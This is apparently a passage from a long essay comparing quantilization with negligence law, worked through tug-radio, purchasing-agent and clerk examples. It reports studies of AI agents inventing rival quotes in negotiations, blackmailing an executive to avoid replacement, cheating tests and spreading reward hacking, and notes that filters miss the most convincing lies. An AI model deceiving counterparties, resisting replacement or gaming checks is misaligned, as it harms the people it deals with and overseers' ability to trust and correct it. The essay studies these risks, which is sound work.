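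In Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*, the economist Anton Korinek says that using AI is on its way to becoming part of the professional standard but isn't there yet. He thinks that would take professional guidelines, validated standards, and clear evidence that AI is superior.

A tool's better average accuracy may not be enough to create a duty to use it. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that even when a tool beats human experts in tests, a professional may reasonably decline to use it because of what they can't know about it. A tug master could compare a forecast with the sky and the barometer, but a doctor who gets an unexplained answer from a model may have no way to tell whether it is wrong for this patient. Better explanations and official guidance would weaken this defense.

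### The UK statement on failing to use AI

The most detailed recent treatment is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for technology, published it in July 2026. The statement describes how existing law would probably apply and has no legal force of its own, but English judges have directly adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

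Lavy and colleagues conclude that a professional can be negligent for failing to use AI. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reproduces passages in which they ask whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have used it in that context. The answer depends on any guidance from professional bodies and on expert evidence about what competent professionals do. They don't treat the technology as a special case, since AI "in a professional's hands, is a tool" like any other. One example is a solicitor in a large commercial case who never advises the client to consider an AI tool for reviewing huge numbers of documents.

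Another example is a radiologist who doesn't use an AI system that is good at finding tumors. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that the *Bolam* test will remain central here. A radiologist who reads scans unaided would then be safe from liability as long as a responsible body of radiologists did the same and could defend it logically. The need for a logical defense could create a duty to use the tool before most radiologists do. If a hospital already has a system that reliably finds tumors its doctors miss, "we have always read the scans ourselves" may not withstand logical analysis. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, expects the standard of care to change as AI tools become more capable and more widely used.

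Using AI carelessly can also be negligent. The statement lists failing to investigate a new system before using it for clients, failing to test it for the task and failing to oversee its output. Clyde & Co notes that requiring human oversight is hard to reconcile with tools that may be more accurate than the clinician overseeing them. The senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), discussing AI in legal work in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, said that lawyers already accept deficiencies and risks from human actors and should be wary of "illogically holding AI to a different standard". He also insisted that a human check everything an AI produces before anyone relies on it.

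Anyone who sues over a failure to use AI must also prove that using it would have changed the outcome. That was easy in *The T.J. Hooper*, because the masters admitted that a forecast would have sent them into the Breakwater. In Minnesota Lawyer's *Experts foresee legal malpractice risk for those who eschew AI* (2026), the commentator Lamoureux predicts that clients will struggle to show what a particular tool would have produced from a given prompt at a given time. The radiologist's patient may find this easier to prove, since an expert could run the old scan through the system. By the time of the trial, however, the supplier may have replaced the version the hospital could have used.

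## One decision judged by both limits

The tug owners' choice to sail without radios is a good case for comparing the two limits, because a quantilizer could have made it and a court judged it. In an example with a few invented numbers, the limits lead to opposite conclusions.

### A fleet with one radio in ten

Suppose that each tug tows a cargo worth $100,000 and that one tug in ten carries a working radio, which costs $100 a voyage. The chance of losing the cargo is 1% without a radio and 0.2% with one, so the expected loss is $1,000 without a radio and $200 with one. Across all tugs, the expected loss per voyage averages 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $200, or $920.

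One owner lets a quantilizer equip the fleet. Its proxy score is the money saved on equipment, which leaves out the cost of lost cargo. Sailing without a radio scores best and makes up nine-tenths of the base distribution. With q = 0.5, the top half contains no radios, so here the quantilizer behaves exactly like a maximizer and never chooses one. Its expected loss is $1,000, well under its cap of $1,840, which is twice the base distribution's expected loss of $920. The cap is higher than the expected loss of even the worst option on the list, so it rules nothing out.

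A court using Hand's formula would set the $100 cost of a radio against the $800 reduction in expected loss and find a breach.

| Who equips the tug | Voyages with a radio | Expected cargo loss | Loss plus cost of radios |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trade, or an imitator (q = 1) | 10% | $920 | $930 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | None | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Maximizer | None | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Owner who meets the legal test | All | $200 | $300 |

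No value of q solves the problem. Up to q = 0.9 the quantilizer leaves every radio ashore, and at q = 1 it copies the tug owners, who leave their radios ashore on 90% of voyages. The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains the assumption that fails here, which is that people who set a goal will account for mistakes they often make themselves. The score doesn't count leaving the radio ashore as a mistake.

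Suppose the owner corrects the score so that it counts lost cargo. Boats with radios now rank first, but they make up only a tenth of the base distribution. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer carries a radio on 20% of voyages, and the expected loss falls only to $840. Carrying one on every voyage requires a q of 0.1 or less, and at q = 0.1 any harm still missing from the score can reach ten times the human level.

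### A safer method that nobody has used

Suppose an inventor offers a new pump that costs $50 a voyage and cuts the chance of losing the cargo to 0.05%, even without a radio. The expected loss is $50, so the pump is cheaper and safer than a radio. Nobody has used it yet, so its probability in the base distribution is zero. The quantilizer cannot choose it at any value of q, even if it has the highest score.

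The guarantee depends on this restriction because, as Carey notes, all the hidden harm could lie in an action that people never take. The restriction can also prevent disasters. MIRI gives the example of a system told to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by increasing deaths from another disease. If people would never consider that plan, a quantilizer won't choose it.

A court would let the owner fit the pump, since departing from custom counts against a defendant only when it adds risk. Whether the owner has to fit it depends on what he could know. The figures above would take years of voyages to collect, so on the first day he has only the inventor's tests. Amelie Berz argues on Oxford Law Blogs that doctors have the same difficulty when they are offered a new AI tool.

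A court would probably allow the pump at first and might require it once its record was good. An owner who installed it without checking that it worked in rough water might also be negligent if it failed and a cargo was lost. Quantilization could partly avoid this problem by asking a person for help, as the cautious imitator described earlier does, because the person can choose the pump.

### A pattern of voyages and a single voyage

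The quantilizer's cap limits average harm over many decisions, while a court usually judges one. Suppose instead that nine tugs in ten carried radios. With q = 0.5 and the original score, the quantilizer would send tugs out without a radio on 20% of voyages. Its expected loss would be $360, within a cap of $560. If a tug without a radio lost its cargo, the owner could not defend himself by pointing to the other 80% of voyages, or by explaining that the software had chosen at random to send that tug out without one.

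The court would also consider the circumstances of that voyage. On a short summer trip up a river, a radio might reduce the expected loss by only $10, and sailing without one would not be a breach. A quantilizer can treat such trips differently only if the designer has a separate base distribution for them or a score that reflects their lower risk.

An average also leaves out who suffers the harm. If all the voyages without radios carried one customer's coal, the fleet's expected loss would still be $360 a voyage, but that customer's would be $1,000. The owner couldn't answer the customer's claim by showing that other customers' coal was safer.

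Strangers, as well as customers, can claim for negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) prefers negligence to product liability for advanced AI partly because it covers anyone a careless act might foreseeably injure. Product liability developed to protect buyers, and a company that thinks mainly of its customers may neglect other people, as carmakers have often put passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians'.

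### Before the voyage and after the loss

A quantilizer's limit applies before the tug leaves port and doesn't depend on a loss or a lawsuit. A court normally acts after the loss, but the prospect of a lawsuit can still change what owners do beforehand. An owner who expects to pay for every cargo that a radio would have saved will spend $100 to avoid $800 of expected liability.

Ramakrishnan also expects that prospect to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society depends on them to find. He therefore wants regulation in advance, with government bodies or independent experts checking that developers look for dangers and reduce them.

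*Operational Agency* applies the tug case to the records that AI systems produce. It argues that the availability of safety logs and risk assessments creates a duty to act on them, just as the availability of radios created a duty to monitor the weather. On this view, an owner whose logs showed the software leaving every radio ashore could not rely on the cap. But if logs can prove carelessness, a careless owner has a reason not to keep them, and Ramakrishnan worries about this kind of incentive.

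Quantilization has a clearer advantage when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Suppose one tug in a hundred burns a cheap lamp oil whose vapor is poisonous, and no one knows about the danger. An owner who switches the whole fleet to it is not negligent, because a careful person would not have known either. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would burn it on at most one voyage in fifty, however much money it saved. Unforeseen harm may be common with AI. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that negligence will be hard to prove against developers because agents may cause harm in ways that are difficult to foresee.

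### Who sets the limit

The designer of a quantilizer chooses q, the proxy score and the people whose conduct goes into the base distribution. In the tug example, the choice of people alone could determine whether the tug carries a radio. If the designer learned only from a company that puts a radio on every tug, the quantilizer would include one on every voyage at any value of q. The designer can make these choices in private, without consulting the people whose cargo is at stake.

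In a negligence trial, both sides can call witnesses and dispute what a careful owner would have done, usually before a jury. Legislatures can also settle the matter in advance, as they do with traffic laws. According to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, the law sometimes substitutes a different standard. These standards range from requiring the utmost care to imposing liability only for gross negligence, the failure to take even slight care. People outside the company therefore have several ways to influence the limit.

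A number is easier to apply, though, than a standard such as reasonable care, which, as Patel and colleagues note, calls for broad judgment. Two juries applying that standard may disagree about the same tug, but software can apply q = 0.5 the same way thousands of times, and an auditor with the base distribution can check that it did.

A regulator could reduce the secrecy by fixing q or requiring companies to publish it. But a cargo owner would learn little from q alone, because the cap also depends on how much the trade loses per voyage. At q = 0.5, a loss of $920 a voyage gives a cap of $1,840, and real designers rarely know the loss.

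### Motive and rights

Suppose one skipper leaves his radio ashore because the sky looks clear, and another does so because a rival has paid him to lose the cargo. These are the same action in a base distribution that records only whether a tug carried a radio. A court would treat the second skipper's act as a deliberate wrong and probably a crime. Motive matters much less within negligence law, where Menlove was held liable despite his good intentions.

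The law also protects rights that a calculation of costs can miss. A skipper without a radio could steal one from the next tug. That would cost him nothing and reduce his expected loss by $800, but he has no right to take it, even if the other tug is staying in port. A quantilizer treats theft like any other action, so if one skipper in a thousand steals a radio, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may do so up to once in 500 voyages. Someone applying Hand's formula carelessly might even conclude that the skipper should steal the radio, but courts use the formula to judge precautions, not to excuse theft.

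Ramakrishnan wants negligence law to use these distinctions when AI systems cause harm. In one of his examples, a user sends an AI agent to buy party supplies, and the agent defrauds someone in an unrelated exchange. If a system's conduct closely resembles a deliberate wrong or a crime, he would let the injured person's case go to a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong. He would also allow claims for financial or emotional harm in such cases.

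Ramakrishnan objects, however, to making developers liable only when the model itself was careless. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made the answer up, one could call it negligent. If it relied on a faulty database that the developer supplied, a court would have to decide whether the model should have trusted its developer. He thinks it absurd for the developer's liability to depend on that, since the developer may have been careless in supplying the database.

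### Can a rate settle who was at fault?

When a tug has no radio, blame is easy to assign because the injured party can name the precaution the owner failed to take. With many AI tools, nobody can name such a precaution. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI’s Human Users*, imagines a hospital that misdiagnoses 10% of cancer screenings and uses an AI tool to cut that to 5%. The tool makes different mistakes from doctors, so the patients it misdiagnoses are probably almost entirely different people. If they are all different, then out of 1,000 patients the tool spares 100 a misdiagnosis and misdiagnoses 50 whom doctors would have diagnosed correctly.

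Those 50 would have little chance of compensation, because the hospital was right to use the better tool. Selbst argues that on any theory of negligence, people aren't liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented. He sees the same difficulty in suing the manufacturer. Suppose a sound tool would misread 3 scans in 100 and a defective one misreads 5. Two of those five errors come from the defect, but there may be no way to tell which two.

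English courts have sometimes used statistics to bridge this gap. Berz cites *XYZ v Schering* (2002), a case about whether contraceptive pills had caused heart and circulatory disease. The court asked whether the pills had at least doubled the risk. If a wrong more than doubles a risk, more than half of the injuries among people exposed to it would not have happened otherwise, so it probably caused any particular one. The test requires complete and sound data.

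The tugs pass this test easily. Leaving out the radio raises the chance of loss from 0.2% to 1%, so a radio would have saved eight of every ten cargoes lost without one. But suppose a radio reduced the chance only to 0.6%. It would prevent $400 of expected loss for $100, so leaving it out would still be a breach. But it would save only four of every ten lost cargoes, so no cargo owner could prove from the statistics that it would probably have saved his. If no one had better evidence, the tug owner might pay for none of the ten, although his carelessness caused four of the losses. In the real case, the masters' own admission supplied that evidence.

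Berz reports that many evidence scholars consider mathematical probability incompatible with how judges find facts, partly because it treats a defendant as no different from his peers. A statistical link can also be a coincidence, so courts have looked for other support, such as a plausible explanation of how one thing causes the other.

People who see liability mainly as a way to reduce accidents are more willing to judge by rates. *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) sets out a test based on averages. Software that copied the tug trade exactly would pass this test, because it would lose cargoes at the average rate, but a court judging each voyage would find a breach nine times out of ten.

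In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that the public will care more about individual cases than about statistics, and will ask after each serious crash whether a human driver would have done better. Koopman and Widen treat lower overall risk as only one requirement. They argue that a vehicle also should not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people.

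The disagreement is largely about what liability is for. If it exists to reduce accidents, the hospital's lower error rate is a good reason not to hold it liable. Selbst cares more about compensating the people who get hurt, and he concedes that the link between one careless act and one injury matters less on an economic view. His suggestions include insurance and strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault. Either could compensate the 50 patients without a finding that the hospital was careless. But the tug owner's customers may want a court to find that he should have bought a radio.

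### Applying both limits to the same fleet

Under the legal test, the tugs would carry radios, and the quantilizer's cap would limit harm nobody had foreseen. An owner could try to get both benefits by removing every option a court would probably condemn and quantilizing what remains. Every tug would then carry a radio, and the expected loss would fall to $200.

But removing options weakens the cap. Tugs with radios make up only a tenth of the trade, so when the owner removes the others, the share of each remaining option grows tenfold. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer can then double that share. If every tug that burns the poisonous lamp oil also has a radio, the oil's share of voyages could rise from 1% to 20%, compared with at most 2% if the owner had kept the other tugs. Raising q to 1 would lower it only to 10%.

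## How ordinary wrongdoing enters a human baseline

In the tug example, leaving the radio ashore was the usual practice, so software based on that practice left radios ashore too. But selecting for a high proxy score can also turn wrongdoing that few people commit into an agent's normal behavior.

### Buyers who invent a rival offer

Suppose a company builds a purchasing agent from records of how its human buyers bargain with suppliers. In 5% of deals, the buyer invents a cheaper offer from a rival supplier, and those deals end with the best prices. The agent's proxy score is how low a price it gets, which leaves out the money the supplier loses by matching an offer that doesn't exist. If each lie costs the supplier $100, the human buyers cause an average hidden cost of $5 per deal.

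| Agent | Deals in which it lies | Lies in a million deals | Hidden cost per deal | Cap on hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 5% | 50,000 | $5 | $5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 10% | 100,000 | $10 | $10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 50% | 500,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | 100% | 1,000,000 | $100 | $100 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 1,000,000 | $100 | None |

At q = 0.1, the agent picks from the best tenth of deals, and half the deals in that tenth involve lying. At q = 0.05, every deal it can pick involves lying.

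The guarantee holds in every row, but the quantilizer's hidden cost always equals the maximum allowed, 1/q times the buyers' $5. A KL limit would not help much either, because an agent that lies in every deal is only 3 nats from the human buyers.

A human baseline protects best against acts that people would never take, and inventing a rival offer is not one of them.

Quantilizing increases only the kinds of wrongdoing that raise the proxy score. If such wrongdoing always scores best and makes up a share w of what people do, the agent does it in w/q of its decisions, or in all of them once q falls to w. By contrast, suppose another 5% of buyers insult the supplier and pay more as a result. Their deals rank last, so an agent with q = 0.9 never insults anyone.

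Wrongdoing increases less when it succeeds only some of the time. Suppose people lie in 5 of every 100 deals, and 40% of those lies get a price in the best tenth. The best tenth then contains 2 lies and 8 honest deals, so an agent with q = 0.1 lies in 20% of its deals, four times the human rate. If every lie got a price in the best tenth, the agent would lie at ten times the human rate.

### Whether lies win better prices

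Lies in real bargaining seem to help, but much less than in the example. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had thirteen language models negotiate business deals with each other and used other models to judge how often each one lied. Grok 4's lie rate was about 11% and Gemini 3 Pro's was about 40%. A one-unit increase in the gap between the two sides' lie rates was associated with only about 3 percentage points more of the joint gains. An agent that selected the best prices from similar records would lie more often than the negotiators it learned from, but probably not ten times as often.

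The same analysis found that negotiators with better reputations, again as rated by the judges, took a smaller share of the gains. Selecting negotiators on price may therefore favor people whom others trust less, even when they tell no outright lies.

Lying was often more common when there was only price to negotiate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate rose from 23% in deals with several terms to 50% in price-only deals, and o4-mini's rose from 6% to 47%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs, urgency or outside quotes are hard to check, and that a negotiator discussing only price has few other arguments. A purchasing agent that scores itself on price is in a similar position.

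Some agents have learned to invent offers without a human baseline. *EvoEmo* (2025) describes price-negotiation agents that researchers evolved by repeatedly keeping those with the highest payoffs. Some of the sellers became manipulative. The paper explains that a white lie about "another interested buyer" would survive this process because it raises the payoff, which includes no penalty for lying.

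The lie has also appeared in Vending-Bench, a test in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. The agent manages stock and prices and negotiates with suppliers for a simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs, which created the test, reports in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". Andon Labs also found Claude Opus 5 inventing competitors' quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

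Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deception of this kind by Claude Opus 4.8, but the model earned much less than its predecessor. Honesty may not have been the main reason, because the model also sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as its predecessor did. These results come from simulations whose instructions reportedly push the agent to do whatever it takes to make money, so they don't show how often an agent would lie in an ordinary purchasing job.

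### How often people lie for a small gain

The 5% in the example is invented, and laboratory research suggests the true rate could be much higher. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments, each using one of four tasks, in which 44,050 participants could gain by lying.

| Task | How a participant gains by lying | Estimated share who lied |
|---|---|---|
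| Sender–receiver game | Telling another player that the worse option will earn that player more | 51% |
| Die roll | Reporting a higher number than the one rolled | 52% at most |
| Matrix task | Claiming to have solved more number puzzles | 48% |
| Coin flip | Reporting the winning side after a losing toss | About 30% |

Most people did not lie as much as they could have. In the matrix tasks, participants falsely claimed to have solved, on average, 17% of the puzzles they had failed. When a die roll paid a dollar a point, the average claim was equivalent to $4.24, compared with $3.50 if everyone had been honest.

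An agent that learned from these participants and selected for winnings would falsely report wins more often than they did. After a losing coin toss, the participants reported a win about 31% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would do so 62% of the time, and one with q = 0.3 would do so after every loss.

The sender–receiver game most resembles the buyer's lie, because one person profits by misleading another. In the other tasks the money usually comes from the experimenter, and it is less clear who loses. Stakes in such experiments tend to be small, and Gerlach and colleagues found more dishonesty in laboratories than in field studies. They also found signs that journals had favored striking results. Some false reports in the matrix tasks may be miscounts.

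Data Colada, a blog that scrutinizes behavioral research, argues that even the coin-flip studies differ too much to compare or combine meaningfully. Allegations of fraud and several retractions have since damaged confidence in research on dishonesty more generally. No single percentage is therefore a safe estimate of how often buyers lie, but a designer has little reason to assume the rate is below 5%.

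### Giving people and AI agents the same chance to cheat

To say that an AI agent behaves no worse than people, a researcher needs to know how people behave in the same situation. Many tests of AI misconduct have no human comparison group.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in which participants instructed human or machine agents on tasks where cheating paid. Participants did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. The larger difference was that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the machines' compliance with these instructions but usually did not end it.

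A manager who wants a human buyer to cite an invented offer has to find a buyer willing to lie. Records of completed deals may not show this safeguard, because a buyer who refuses to lie either makes an ordinary honest deal or makes no deal. An AI agent trained on those records can learn how often buyers lied without learning that some refused orders to lie.

The study also applies to whoever designs the agent. Its preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people requested more cheating when they could choose training examples or set a general goal instead of giving explicit instructions. A manager who would never write "invent a rival offer" might still ask for the lowest price and set q at 0.05. The designer of a quantilizer faces the same temptation, because they control the training examples, the goal and q.

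*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models' choices in standard economic games with existing data on people. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, DeepSeek gave more than people did and Qwen gave less. This measures generosity, which doesn't show how often a negotiator lies. Zhu and colleagues had business students negotiate with each other and with GPT-5, but their main results give no lie rate for the students.

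The lack of a human comparison group matters most for the best-known tests. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, language models worked in simulated companies and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates from 79% for DeepSeek-R1 to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Some developers' newer models score much lower, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0 to 1% in a later series of similar tests. Critics of the original scenario argued that it made blackmail so attractive that many sane people would have done the same, which the models' results alone can't confirm or refute.

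Even if most people would commit blackmail in the same situation, that would not excuse the models. LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, points to a run in which GPT-4.5 weighed the risk of acting unethically and then wrote the extortion email. If a person had reasoned that way, a court would call it intent. How many other people would have done the same might affect the sentence, but not whether the act was blackmail.

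AI agents also differ so much from one another that there is no general rate of wrongdoing to compare with people's. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) gave seven models the same opportunity to cheat, in teams where another agent stayed silent, behaved honestly or cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45% of the time with an honest teammate and 98% with one that cheated.

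That last result suggests that an agent may also pick up wrongdoing from the records it reads while working, even if its training was clean. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents first worked on a problem whose record either contained a cheat that had been accepted or was empty. They then got a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen the accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. A fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, so most of the effect disappeared when the conversation wasn't carried over. A purchasing agent that opens a file of the company's most successful past negotiations could be affected in the same way.

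### Removing the lies first

The obvious fix is to delete wrong acts from the records before the agent learns from them. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 deals contain lies and the company's filter catches nine in ten of those. That leaves 5 deals with lies among the remaining 955, so the rate falls from 5% to about 0.5%.

| q | Deals with a lie, no filter | Deals with a lie, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
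| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 52% |
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% |

At q = 0.1, the agent lies about as often as the buyers did in the unfiltered records, because selecting the best tenth makes lies ten times more common and cancels the filter's tenfold reduction. At q = 0.01, the agent lies in about half of its deals. For an agent with q = 0.1 to lie in no more than one of every 1,000 deals, the filter could miss only about one lie in 500.

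These figures assume that a missed lie scores like any other lie. But believable lies are more likely to be missed, and they probably get the best prices. If so, the missed lies will concentrate near the very top of the ranking.

A filter also deletes honest deals by mistake. A buyer who truthfully mentions a cheaper offer may use the same words as one who makes it up, so the filter can't distinguish them from the transcript alone. The company could remove the lies by deleting every deal that mentions a rival offer, but then the agent could never bargain with a real offer, which is a proper way to get a lower price.

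Checking the agent's proposed messages works slightly less well than cleaning its training records. At q = 0.1 with unfiltered records, 50 of every 100 proposed messages are lies. The same filter, applied to the messages, stops 45 of them, leaving 5 lies among the 55 messages sent, or about 9%. Doing both helps only if the second check catches lies that the first one missed.

### Learning from more honest people

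The company could instead learn only from buyers who rarely lie. If those buyers lie in 1% of deals, an agent with q = 0.1 lies in 10% of its deals, down from 50%. With q = 0.01, it still lies in every deal.

The company first has to find these buyers, and managers see prices more easily than lies. If they choose the buyers with the best results, they will choose more liars than they would at random, which has the same effect as lowering q.

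People who are honest in one job may not stay honest in another. Gerlach and colleagues found that dishonesty varied with the size of the reward, who bore the cost, and the person's age and gender. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, Hertwig says dishonesty "is not simply an individual characteristic" but interacts with the environment. A buyer who never invented an offer while on a fixed salary might start when a bonus depends on the price.

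Colleagues also influence how honestly people behave. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis covering 10,923 participants, found that groups were more dishonest when financial incentives were high and when their dishonesty did not harm outsiders. Over repeated rounds, members of a group also behaved alike. Records from one office may therefore contain much less or much more dishonesty than the company average, and an outsider who looks only at the prices can't easily tell which.

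### Adding rules that the score cannot override

Unlike a filter on the records, a rule can apply to every message the agent sends, whatever the base distribution contains. For example, the software could let the agent mention a competing price only if the company's files contain a matching quote. This would prevent the agent from inventing a rival offer at any value of q.

This works because the company can describe the wrong act precisely and has the information to check for it. Other tricks are harder to define, such as hinting at interest from other suppliers or pretending to be about to walk away, without citing a price. If 2% of buyers use these tricks and get the next-best prices, an agent with q = 0.02 will use them in every deal once the rule has stopped invented offers. The company would then have to write another rule, and perhaps more after that.

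Rules that exist only as instructions give mixed results. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents tasks in which a test contradicted the specification, so they could pass only by departing from the specification. The original instructions mentioned the test and the specification without saying which took priority, and five models cheated in 88% of episodes. With one added sentence stating the priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes. In 279, the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict.

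By contrast, *CheatBench* (2026) tested nine agents with general reminders, such as "Don't cheat!", and found that these could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is plausible that an agent follows an instruction that settles a particular conflict more reliably than one that only asks for good behavior.

Knowing a law does not ensure that a model will follow it. According to TechRepublic, Claude Opus 5 recognized during the vending test that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved toward similar arrangements. A software rule that blocks price-fixing would not depend on how the model interprets the law.

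Legal rules cover only what legislators have thought to forbid, and companies do not always want to enforce them. Designers may even copy a common violation on purpose, as when they program automated cars to roll through stop signs.

### Using what people approve of

People often disapprove of things they do, as the AAA Foundation survey showed for texting while driving. A designer could therefore ask buyers which bargaining tactics they consider acceptable, and base the agent's behavior on their answers instead of on how they bargain.

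Suppose 4% of surveyed buyers think inventing an offer is acceptable. If the designer turns approval rates into a base distribution and gives the tactic a probability of 4%, an agent with q = 0.1 will use it in 40% of deals. Selection concentrates minority opinions as it does minority conduct. Allowing only tactics that a large majority accepts is safer and excludes the invented offer.

A majority rule can't protect against an act that nobody thought to ask about. Tobia's experiments suggest that approval also depends partly on how common a practice is. If most buyers invented offers, some people who now condemn the tactic might come to see it as a normal part of negotiating.

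Researchers can at least measure what people expect of an AI in simple cases. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked participants to rate how appropriate various choices were in two games about dividing money, when either a person or a language model made the decision. They rated an even split most appropriate in both cases. Bargaining over a price is less clear, because many people accept some bluffing from a human negotiator but might not accept it from software.

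An agent that can state what people approve of may still act against it. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reproduces a test item about a job applicant who has no other offers. When the question is whether bluffing about competing offers is ethical, the sample answer is that it is unethical. When a hiring manager asks the applicant about other offers, the sample answer is that the applicant has a slightly higher one. A designer who uses what people approve of as the standard therefore has to check the agent's conduct as well as its opinions.

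### Whether the law already screens out common wrongdoing

A defender of the reasonable-person standard can reply that it avoids most of these difficulties. A court would ask whether the buyer deceived the supplier, rather than start with what buyers do and try to remove the bad parts. Pointing out that many other buyers do the same would be a poor defense. In negligence cases, a jury can find an entire trade careless, as Judge Hand did with the tugs, and under negligence per se it usually can't excuse a violation because it is common.

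The reply is strong for wrongs that people recognize as wrongs. Jurors who have texted at the wheel can still condemn a driver who hit a cyclist while typing, and the survey suggests that most would. If about half of participants lie in a sender–receiver game, a jury of twelve will almost certainly include people who would have lied too, but they might still disapprove of the lie when they heard about it from the victim.

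But a supplier can't easily check whether an offer was invented, so it may never find out, and few such lies will reach a court. Like the filter, the law misses some lies, and these tend to be the ones that work best. A company that studied court records to learn which tactics to avoid would find little about invented offers.

The standard is weakest when jurors share the fault. Jaeger's experiment suggests that people judge carelessness less harshly when it is common. Prejudice can do more damage, because people may not see it as a fault. In 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old. The men admitted the killing in a magazine a few months later. This was a criminal trial and an extreme case, but the reasonable-person standard also depends on what ordinary people are willing to condemn.

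The same problem can be harder to notice in purchasing. Suppose buyers bargain harder with suppliers who speak with a foreign accent, and get better prices. An imitator would copy the habit, and a quantilizer would select for it. A jury whose members share the habit might see only firm bargaining. A filter built from their judgments would then have no examples of objections, so it would leave those deals in the records.

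Legal procedure offers some protection. Several jurors have to agree, lawyers can challenge jurors who seem biased, and an appeals court can correct a judge. Legislatures have also passed anti-discrimination laws that override local habits. An engineer who replaces the jury with a language model loses most of these checks, and the models that Patel and colleagues tested had biases of their own.

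## What changes when the agent is more capable than people

An agent that can do much more than typical people may need to do better than misbehave no more often than they do. It could do more damage each time it misbehaves, or make the same mistake in thousands of places at once. Even if it causes no more harm than people do, its owner might deserve more blame than a person would if the agent ignored dangers it could easily have avoided.

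### The same conduct with more power

People do limited harm partly because they are weak, slow and afraid of getting caught. Suppose a phone company allows its clerks to open a customer's records only when that customer calls. In one shift out of 1,000, a clerk breaks the rule out of curiosity and has time to read 20 records, an average of 0.02 records a shift. The company gives the job to software that breaks the rule just as often but reads a million records each time. The average rises to 1,000 records a shift, 50,000 times the human figure, but an auditor who counted only broken rules would see no change.

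A quantilizer's cap can fail in the same way, because the proof assumes that each action does a fixed but unknown amount of harm, whoever takes it. If an action can do up to s times as much harm when the agent takes it, the cap rises from 1/q to s/q times the human level. With q = 0.5 and s = 50,000, the agent could do 100,000 times as much harm as the clerks. The designer can restore the original cap by listing "read 20 records" and "read a million records" as different actions, since no clerk has ever read a million. But the designer has to know which differences matter, and some are harder to spot than the number of records read. An unusually persuasive sales pitch, for example, may look much like any other on paper.

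Clerks also hold back because the company logs the records they open and can fire them. Their past conduct therefore shows how people behave when someone may be watching. In the coin-flip experiments, where nobody could tell who had lied, a sizable minority did. An imitation model trained on the clerks' records might copy their restraint everywhere, or it might learn that people behave worse when nobody is checking and do the same whenever the logs are off.

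The company could give the software a clerk's limits, such as handling only 20 records a shift. This would work well here, but it would remove much of the reason for buying the software.

Greater capability raises both average and worst-case harm, but it doesn't obviously make the agent's conduct more blameworthy. A clerk who would read a million records if he could is arguably no better than software that does. The company that deploys the software is easier to blame, because it greatly increased the harm that a known bad habit could do.

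### One policy, many copies

Suppose 10,000 small firms each employ a bookkeeper who has a 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule, which would lose the firm $1,000. If the bookkeepers make their mistakes independently, about 100 firms will lose money, and the total loss will almost always fall between $70,000 and $130,000. Now suppose all the firms use the same program, which also has a 1% chance of misreading the rule. Usually no firm loses money, but one time in a hundred they all do, and the total loss is $10 million.

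The average loss is $100,000 in both cases, so a limit on average harm allows both. But the averages are equal only if the total harm is the sum of the firms' losses. If a loss of $10 million would also bankrupt the firms' insurer and cost other people $40 million, the program's average loss rises by $400,000, while the bookkeepers' hardly changes.

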